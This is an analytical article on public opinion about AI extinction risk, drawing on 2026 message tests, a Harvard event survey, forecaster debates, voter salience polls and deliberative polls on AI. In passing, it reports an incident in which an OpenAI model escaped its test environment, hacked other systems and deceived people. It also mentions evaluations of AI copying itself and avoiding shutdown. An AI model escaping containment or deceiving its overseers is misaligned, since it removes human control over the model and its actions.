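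Of the six themes for messages about AI, jobs did best, children also did well and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

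The method forces people to choose, which has the same drawback as asking them to pick disasters from a list. One theme has to come last even if every message would persuade thousands of people to write to Congress. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average, and a single line about an AI therapist badly hurt the score for mental health. The researchers' aims also matter. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no reason to want that theme to fail, but their paper argues that campaigns should lead with everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy.

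The Engagious tests suggest that it may be hard to persuade people to worry about extinction partly because it seems hypothetical. The consultancy ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. The first-round script relied on the warnings from AI company heads that had convinced liberals more than conservatives.

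For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had seemed like conjecture now seemed real.

This is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an argument that AI makes people dumber, and added an acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction. Its summary doesn't say how many people took part, how they scored each passage or who paid for the work. Focus groups are also better for finding out why an argument works than for estimating how many people it would persuade.

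In the first round, participants supported six specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If the same is true of the wider public, support for regulation is poor evidence that people fear extinction, and persuading them to fear it may add little to that support.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University spent about an hour on the argument, rather than the seconds it takes to read a headline or slogan. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

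*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience taken before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded, AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction alone. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

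People who said they had known less about the subject changed their views more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

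We would expect this pattern if people learn most from an argument the first time they hear it. It would also fit Zaller's account, in which a new consideration has more influence on someone who has few others to weigh against it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just found the talk eye-opening may have decided in hindsight that they had known very little before, which would produce some of the same pattern.

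The audience was also far from typical. Its mean estimate before anyone spoke was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, although that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Most people who attend an evening event about a book with that title are presumably already interested in its argument. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise falls from 6.4 points to 4.4.

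The event also had no control group, and participants may have felt some pressure to be polite, even in an anonymous poll. A control group could have shown that the event caused the change, but not whether people were moved by good arguments or by hearing one side from a skilled advocate, who also helped write up the results. Deliberative polls are designed to avoid this problem.

### Whether well-informed people converge

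If disagreement about extinction came mainly from ignorance, people who studied both sides for long enough should end up closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tested this in April and May 2023. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped find the participants who were worried about AI.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in predicting world events, and the other two were specialists. In a forecasting tournament the year before, all 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 1%.

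For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. The study had no control group, so a reader who saw only the medians might have credited the debate with changes that came from the news.

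The two groups understood each other's arguments. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked them for the best arguments on each side, they gave similar lists. Both groups also expected AI to surpass humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is very hard and that long theoretical arguments are often wrong. The concerned group reasoned from the fate of other species, many of which died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

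The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. There is a mathematical reason why sceptics can't expect to move much. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If someone now says 0.1%, and q is the chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to at least 1%, then

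q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 10%

The sceptic must therefore think it at least 90% likely that the evidence will leave their estimate below 1%.

Events since 2023 haven't shown whether specialists or superforecasters judge extinction risk better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did win one by then. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But across all the questions with known answers, the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than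 they had nine months earlier, though this doesn't mean their views had moved closer together.

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed strongly don't represent the public. Most voters have thought far less about extinction and are less invested in an answer, so their views may shift more, as those of the newcomers at Harvard did. The exchange does show that people can know the arguments and still disagree widely, which undermines any claim that the public would certainly share one side's view if it understood the issue.

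The sceptics' low estimates didn't make them indifferent. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. But one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as to a 25% chance.

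## Checking how much the concern weighs against other things

Legislators often respond less to how many people are concerned about an issue than to its salience, the weight people give it compared with other issues. A senator deciding whether to spend a year on an AI bill wants to know how many people would vote differently because of it, and she can lose votes even if the bill is popular. In an invented example, 70% of her voters support the bill and 30% oppose it. If backing it wins over 1% of the supporters, she gains 0.7% of the electorate. If it drives away 5% of the opponents, perhaps because they work in the industry, she loses 1.5%.

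Concern and salience can differ because people can tell pollsters they worry about any number of issues, but in an election they have one vote per contest, which has to reflect their views on everything from rent to foreign wars.

### Expecting extinction and ranking AI

In Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought extinction by AI was likely and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The poll also found that 25% thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two. Subtraction gives the other figures in this table, which shows how far the two groups overlap.

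| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction by AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Does not think it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of people who thought extinction likely ranked AI as a top issue (2 in 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). About 2% of voters gave both answers, close to the 1.6% (27% × 6%) we would expect if the answers were unrelated. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have made people hardly any more likely to rank it as a top issue.

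Because of rounding, the 2% could be from 1% to 3%, so the 7% could be from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten of the people who expected extinction put two other issues first.

The table also shows that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or data centres. If a politician wins their votes by promising to act on AI, concern about extinction isn't necessarily the reason.

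### AI as a voting issue in the autumn

By October, AI looked much more important to voters, but mainly because respondents could name more issues. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, and 35% named AI among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The economy was at 85%, the cost of living at 84%, health care at 69% and the Iran war at 64%. These five figures add up to 337%, so respondents named more than three issues on average, whereas The Argument allowed only two. The rise from 6% to 35% therefore can't show how much the September warnings changed people's priorities.

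The economy also ranked first in other polls. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), when voters had to pick a single issue on election day, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for AI and all other issues combined.

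Some of AI's 35% probably reflects local disputes over data centres. EconoTimes also reports a Gallup survey in which 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, and a Quinnipiac poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Someone who votes against a candidate over a data centre may care about electricity bills and have no view on extinction.

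### What people would give up for safety

Pollsters can also measure how much a concern weighs by asking what people would sacrifice for it. The simplest questions about the pace of AI don't do this. In late September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from a probability panel how fast AI was developing in the United States. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow.

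The warnings earlier that month seem to have changed this total very little. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question from 29 May to 1 June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly. But the parties were further apart in September. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's. The method may account for part of this difference, since YouGov surveys volunteers and AP-NORC surveys a random sample. The wider gap also fits the earlier evidence that worry about AI is becoming a left-wing view.

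AP-NORC then asked people to rate the importance of several aims for the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half thought the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. However, respondents could rate every aim as important and didn't have to choose between control and competition.

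The questions below do weigh safety against something else. They include one from Fox News, described by Balara (2025) in *Fox News Poll*, and two from the September 2026 Politico and Public First survey.

| Choice | Pollster | Safer option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 86% support | 9% oppose |
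| Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Four options for the pace of development | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down | 23% chose another option or none |
| Pause development or continue | Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 48% | 31% |
| Accept falling behind other countries for safety, or take the risk in order to lead | Politico and Public First, September 2026 | 43% | 37% |

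Support for the safer option falls by half between the top row and the bottom row. The 86% is less impressive than it looks, because 64% of Americans already think AI is moving too fast. For them, slower development is hardly a sacrifice and is a second reason to choose the safer option.

Fox News and Politico both mentioned foreign competition but got very different results. Voters who told Fox News that they preferred a careful approach could still hope that the United States would stay ahead. Politico made the loss explicit, and the four-to-one majority for caution became a lead of six points. The polls were also nine months apart, but if anything the news in between should have increased support for caution. With 2,064 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between 43% and 37% is about

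1.96 × √((0.43 + 0.37 − 0.06²) / 2,064) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points before weighting. The lead is probably real, but it is thin, and one person in five chose neither side.

Offering a middle option affects people's answers as much as naming a drawback does. Politico found 48% in favour of a pause, while Quinnipiac, about ten days later, found 30% in favour of stopping until safety can be evaluated. Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down instead, and 47% did. If Quinnipiac's respondents had faced Politico's choice and all of the 30% had backed a pause, reaching 48% would have taken another 18% of the sample, equal to about four in ten of those who chose to slow down. CBS News and the AI Policy Institute also found that people preferred milder measures to a stop or a ban.

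Support for a pause is higher still when the question includes no middle option and no downside to pausing. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until the technology was proven safe.

According to Landymore, Kamala Harris's voters in the Politico poll preferred a pause to continuing by 58% to 28%, but Donald Trump's voters preferred it by only 44% to 40%. A president who depends on Trump's voters therefore has little electoral reason to order a pause.

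Even people who would pay for safety may be thinking of misuse rather than extinction by an uncontrolled machine. More Americans told Quinnipiac University that they worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents. Safety standards could address both dangers, so support for them doesn't show which one people had in mind.

None of these trade-offs includes a personal sacrifice, such as higher taxes, a lost job or a longer wait for a new medicine. CBS News found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, so asking about delayed cures might reduce support for slowing AI down more than asking about China does.

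### Why worried people might vote on something else

Perhaps many people don't firmly believe what they tell pollsters. Someone who makes up an answer about extinction on the spot has no reason to change her priorities because of it, so if many respondents did this, we would expect the near-zero relationship in The Argument's poll. Outright disbelief is less common. Landymore reports that only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, though people can accept that a warning is sincere without believing it.

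The danger may also seem distant. Jain argues that it stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI's effects in their own lives. In his poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which he describes as the two already most exposed to AI. Similarly, Quinnipiac University found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, but TechSpot reports that only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. People can't sensibly expect to survive human extinction, but they can expect it to happen long after they die. In the 2023 survey by Elsey and Moss, many more people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years than within ten.

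If distance is the main reason, priorities could change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. A legislator who looks only at today's 6% could similarly underestimate how much AI might come to matter to voters.

People may also take the risk seriously but feel unable to do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the film *Terminator* to Ortutay and Sanders, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, but around half expected AI companies to develop advanced AI quickly with minimal safeguards. This shows pessimism about the outcome but not necessarily powerlessness,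 since pessimists sometimes campaign harder. None of these surveys asked people whether they felt powerless.

The remaining explanation is that politicians are to blame, since voters have little reason to choose a candidate on AI if they can't tell the candidates apart or trust none of them. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better. The Washington Times (2026) describes similar distrust in an NBC News poll from March, so it predates the September warnings. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ScienceBlog that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If he is right, low salience is partly a result of political inaction, and politicians who cite it as a reason to wait have the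 causation backwards.

### The same gap on climate change

Climate change is also an issue that more Americans consider a major threat than a top priority, although they have had decades to think about it. In 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 54% of Americans considered climate change a major threat to the country. The following January, 37% told Pew that it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which put it 17th out of 21 issues.

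Many people who rank climate change below the economy have held firm views on it for years. So if someone says they fear extinction by AI but ranks it as a low priority, the low ranking doesn't by itself show that they were guessing when they said they feared it.

The comparison with climate change also suggests that when parties offer a clear choice, an issue may come to matter a great deal to one side while staying low on the national list. Democrats had campaigned for climate action for years and most Republicans had opposed it. By January 2024, 59% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans called it a top priority in Pew's survey. If AI follows the same path, concern could gain influence among Democrats and lose it in any Congress where a bill needs Republican votes. But climate policy has visible costs for particular industries and regions, and AI policy may divide people differently.

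### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that, among people who think extinction likely, a different group should give AI a higher priority:

- If shallow belief is the reason, people who are confident in their answer, and repeat it months later, should rank AI higher than those who waver.
- If it is distance, people who expect extinction within ten years should rank AI higher than those who expect it in a century.
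- If it is powerlessness, the higher ranking should come from people who think a government could prevent extinction.
- If it is the lack of a choice, it should come from people who see a real difference between the parties on AI.

The Argument's poll was large enough for such comparisons. About 812 of its respondents thought extinction likely. If half of them expected it soon and half later, and about 7% ranked AI highly, the margin of error on the difference would be

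1.96 × √(2 × 0.07 × 0.93 / 406) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points before weighting. A difference between 4% and 10% would stand out clearly.

These comparisons could still mislead, because people who care about AI for some other reason are more likely to learn where the parties stand. Researchers could avoid this with an experiment that shows people pairs of invented candidates and randomly varies what each proposes on AI, taxes, health care and abortion. The effect of the AI proposal on people's choices would measure how much weight they give the issue, without anyone having to say how important it is. To test whether the lack of a choice is to blame, researchers could give some pairs the same AI policy and others opposing ones, then ask everyone to rank the issues. To test whether distance matters, they could tell a random half of the participants about a real incident, such as the OpenAI model that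 escaped its test environment, and see whether AI then counts for more against a promise to cut the cost of groceries.

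## Reading a deliberative poll on AI

Some voters may rank AI low because they have never thought about it at length. A deliberative poll gives a sample of the public time to do so, usually a weekend. Meta organised the best-known one on AI with Stanford University in October 2023. By the end, the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive had risen in all four countries.

Results like this have given deliberation a reputation for making people more optimistic about AI. Arnesen, Tai and Serban treat this as an established finding in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* quotes Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, who took the rise as a sign of "the value of informed discussion". But the 2023 forum doesn't justify the further conclusion that informed people worry less, which a politician could use to dismiss any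 poll on extinction as a measure of ignorance.

### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

Fishkin, who invented the method, directs the Stanford lab. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how the lab ran the forum:

1. YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults from its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. 5,476 were interested.
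2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to the forum and put the other 1,502 in a control group.
3. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave.
4. On 28 and 29 October, participants met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged people who hadn't spoken and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
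5. Each group agreed on questions for panels of competing experts, who answered them in plenary sessions.
6. Participants and controls then took the survey again. The final count was 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Polarization* that the organisers randomly assigned people to the two groups. The evening at Harvard had no comparison between randomly assigned groups.

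### More positive about what?

| Country | AI has a positive impact, before and after | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% and 81.7% | 62.0% and 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% and 61.0% | 61.7% and 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% and 74.6% | 64.2% and 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% and 54.4% | 59.5% and 71.3% |

According to a later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the "positive impact" figure combines three questions about AI's impact on people's own everyday life, work environment and personal life. Despite its label, the figure doesn't measure opinion of AI as a whole, and like Quinnipiac's question about daily life, it is weak evidence about fear of extinction.

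Chatbot use, shown in the second column, may also explain the rise. Between the two surveys, the share of American participants who had used a chatbot grew by 11.8 points, while the share who were positive about AI grew by 4.6. If four in ten of the new users liked the chatbot and became positive about AI as a result, that would account for the whole increase. Those participants would have learned from trying a product rather than from weighing arguments.

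### Working out a difference in differences

People may change their answers between two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey set them thinking. Both can affect the control group as much as the participants, so researchers subtract one group's change from the other's:

difference in differences = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing them. On a scale from 0 to 10, American participants rated it 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 after, a fall of 0.97 before rounding. The controls started at almost the same point, 5.14, and their rating fell too, by about 0.37. The forum's own effect was therefore

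−0.97 − (−0.37) = −0.60

Nearly two-fifths of the apparent effect would probably have happened without deliberation. The results for the same proposal in all four countries show how much the control group matters. The control group's change given here is the participants' change minus the published difference in differences.

| Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference in differences |
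|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46, not significant |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, the drop in participants' ratings was highly significant on its own, but the controls' ratings fell half as much, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Brazil has the largest effect, but its controls started at 5.75 and its participants at 5.08. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the forum, which is harder to believe when they start at different levels.

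Chang and colleagues published this calculation for 36 questions in each country. Of the 144 results, 30 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about seven expected by chance. In the United States, only four of the 36 were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The researchers point out that an opinion that stays the same after a weekend of counterarguments is also a considered opinion, so a small effect doesn't mean the forum failed.

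They did not publish a difference in differences for AI's positive impact, so the result that people quote most often is a plain before-and-after comparison. A control group of this size might not have settled the matter anyway. The American rise of 4.6 points was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, which implies a standard error of at least 1.8 points. If the 238 American controls' answers varied as much as those of the 393 participants, the margin of error on the difference in differences would be at least

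1.96 × 1.8 × √(1 + 393 / 238) ≈ 5.7

points. The rise would have fallen inside that margin even if the controls hadn't changed at all. Spain's rise of 8.8 points would have cleared its own margin if the Spanish controls had stayed put.

### Whether informed people worry less

Even if the forum did make people more positive, its results can hardly show what they would think of extinction risk after studying it. Participants spent the weekend on questions about chatbots, such as whether one should remember past conversations, tell offensive jokes or act as a romantic partner. None of the 36 published comparisons concerns extinction or humans losing control of AI, and neither do the eight general statements about AI that participants also rated.

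Even on chatbots, participants seem to have revised their views subject by subject, becoming more worried about some risks and less worried about others. Among Americans, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, a much larger change than in positive views. German concern about privacy and data security rose from 59.1% to 68.8%. In Brazil, agreement that chatbots spread fake news fell from 40.8% to 32.4%.

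Meta's sponsorship is another reason for caution. The company chose the four countries, and its *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the results shaped some of its most basic decisions about product design. A company that makes chatbots wants to know how people would like them to work, and has less reason to ask whether anyone should build much more powerful systems. The outside advisory committee and the competing experts reasonably address the suspicion that Meta steered participants towards particular answers, but not the narrower complaint that a sponsor can influence a poll by choosing its subject. Meta has agreed to support independent researchers who will study the forums' data, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

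The 2023 result is also dated. At a similar forum in November 2025, only 38.2% of American participants started out positive about AI's impact on their lives, 11.6 points fewer than in 2023. Two days of discussion raised this to 47.2%, still below the 49.8% recorded before discussion in 2023. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports a 9.7-point fall from the final figure in 2023, but that figure was 54.4%, which makes the fall 7.2 points. Either way, optimism fell more between the forums than deliberation had raised it in 2023. Anyone who cites the 2023 forum for what informed Americans think of AI is citing opinions from less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

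### Stanford's later polls

Stanford has called both the 2023 and the 2024 forum the "second" in its announcements, so it is safer to identify them by date. The 2023 forum was the second that Meta held with Stanford, and the 2024 forum was the second on generative AI. In October 2024, the forum moved to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports 887 participants, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports 1,033 controls. The share with positive views of AI's impact rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria and by between 8 and 12 points in India, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, but by only 1.1 points in South Africa.

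These participants were also optimistic about AI, with conditions. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that they liked AI agents but were less comfortable with ones that completed tasks without showing users what they were doing. Use of AI rose again, and in Turkey it went from nearly 70% to 84%.

The November 2025 forum on AI glasses and other wearable devices is the clearest example of optimism and caution growing together. Its 319 American participants became nine points more positive about AI in their own lives, but their opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Their support for having no rules on the use of AI glasses in public fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. The report compares participants with controls only before the event, so some of these changes could have happened without the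 forum.

"Don't know" answers about self-directed glasses fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, which matches about half of the extra opposition. Deliberation seems effective at replacing nonattitudes with opinions. Goyal and colleagues found that in the October 2023 forum, the share of answers expressing no opinion fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants, but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls.

The 2025 participants mostly learned vocabulary. On multiple-choice questions, the share who could identify what "frontier AI" means rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, and the share who could define a hallucination rose from 38.4% to 55.0%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, rising from 12.0% to 13.4%.

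Stanford's other two polls of late 2025 were on different subjects:

- **Colorado's AI law.** Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed a state law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, health care and housing, and who should be legally responsible for them. With 52 people, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of almost 14 points before weighting, so the Colorado group could reveal only very large shifts.
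- **AI agents.** In November, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere took part in a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if, for example, an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action.

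The Colorado poll also shows that people can form a considered opinion about a law that is soon replaced. After a federal lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement, the state replaced its AI law with a narrower one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

None of these agendas, as the organisers describe them, included extinction or humanity losing control of AI. The table shows the closest item on each agenda and includes the Norwegian study described below.

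| Poll | Participants | Subject | Nearest it came to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, June and September 2022 | 118 | AI in public services | Whether AI should help decide who gets parole |
| Meta forum, October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Design of chatbots | Whether users should control how predictable a chatbot is |
| Meta forum, October 2024 | 887 in five countries | AI agents | Whether agents should be open about the tasks they complete |
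| Colorado's law, October 2025 | 254 in the US | Decision-making algorithms | Who is legally responsible for an algorithm |
| Meta forum, November 2025 | 319 in the US, plus a group in India | AI glasses | Whether glasses should decide when to record |
| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | AI agents | Whether an agent needs final approval from its user |

Several of these questions are about everyday control, such as being able to switch a device off or refuse a purchase. Researchers who warn of extinction have in mind a system that people can no longer switch off. Someone who insists on approving every purchase may well worry about that too, but we can't tell from these polls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also lists a poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information, and nothing on the list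 has extinction in its title.

### The Norwegian experiment

The best evidence that deliberation can make people more favourable to AI comes from a Norwegian study in which no technology company set the agenda. For *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), researchers randomly selected 24,001 people and recruited 207 of them, of whom 118 deliberated and 89 served as controls. The participants considered whether the government should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which prisoners get parole and which people on sick leave should attend a meeting about returning to work.

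Support ran from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). On refugees, the participants' average rose from 4.28 to 5.22 and the controls' from 4.19 to 4.26, so the difference in differences was

(5.22 − 4.28) − (4.26 − 4.19) = 0.87

The same calculation gives 0.97 for parole and 0.80 for sick leave. These are large effects, between half and three-quarters of the standard deviation in participants' first answers. The controls' answers barely changed, so the news is unlikely to explain the shifts. Participants also rated their knowledge of AI 0.39 points higher afterwards on a five-point scale, while the controls' rating rose by 0.01.

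People who learned more became more favourable to these three uses. All three are limited tasks within a welfare state that many Norwegians presumably trust, and officials could abandon the software if it worked badly. Parole, where a mistake could do the most harm, had the lowest support both before and after, but even there the average participant moved from slightly against to slightly in favour. The study therefore shows that learning about AI doesn't always make people more worried, though it can't show that learning makes them less worried about a danger they never discussed.

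### Who turns up

Fewer than 1% of the Norwegians in the original sample took part. Of the participants, 61% had a higher education, compared with 37% of the whole sample, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. The researchers reweighted their results by age, gender and county and found them essentially unchanged, but the weights did not correct for education or voting, where the participants differed most from the whole sample.

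Meta's 2023 forum had a higher participation rate, with 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed taking part, though those people had already volunteered for a survey panel. Chang and colleagues weighted for education as well as age and gender, and describe the participants as highly representative, but no weighting could correct for enthusiasm about the subject. Around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool, which seems high for October 2023 and may mean that the invitation appealed to people curious about AI.

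Random assignment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Both groups included only people who had said they were interested, so they leave out the 10,868 who weren't. Filling in a second questionnaire is also much easier than giving up a weekend, and about 74% of the control group finished, while only 39% of those invited to the forum took part. The organisers sent the second survey only to invitees who attended, so nobody knows how the absentees' views changed. If people who were already warming to AI were more likely to attend, the forum would seem to have persuaded them.

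For a stricter analysis, researchers would survey everyone invited, including those who did not attend, and compare them all with the control group. This would keep the benefit of random assignment, but the effect would be smaller because most of the people surveyed would not have deliberated. Researchers could also compare the participants' first answers with those of all 16,344 people interviewed. That would show how much the participants' opinions differed from those of people who did not attend, which matters more than any difference in age.

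Defenders of deliberative polling accept that most people will never take part. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that if the sample is representative, its arguments and conclusions should carry some weight with the wider public once the media report them. But it is hard to check whether the sample represents people who find AI boring or alarming enough to avoid a weekend on it.

### Group pressure and polarisation

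Group discussion may also change minds for bad reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found in 2002 that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they deliberate. A group that began uneasy about AI could therefore end up alarmed even if nobody offered a good argument.

Fishkin tries to prevent this by mixing people at random and giving them both sides of each argument. Random mixing helps least where opinion is already lopsided. If 73% of a sample were concerned about a danger, most members would be concerned in about 90% of randomly formed groups of ten. Those groups would have to get most of the opposing case from the briefing papers and the experts.

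Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, about half of which found more polarisation after deliberation and half less. Their own analysis covers the 2023 forum and a much larger one in 2022, on safety in virtual worlds, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries. They measured disagreement by how widely answers were spread. In 2023 it fell on 40 of 44 questions and rose on the other four, while in 2022 it rose on 28 of 71. Among the controls, it rose on only three questions across both years. Deliberation can therefore increase disagreement on some questions and reduce it on others.

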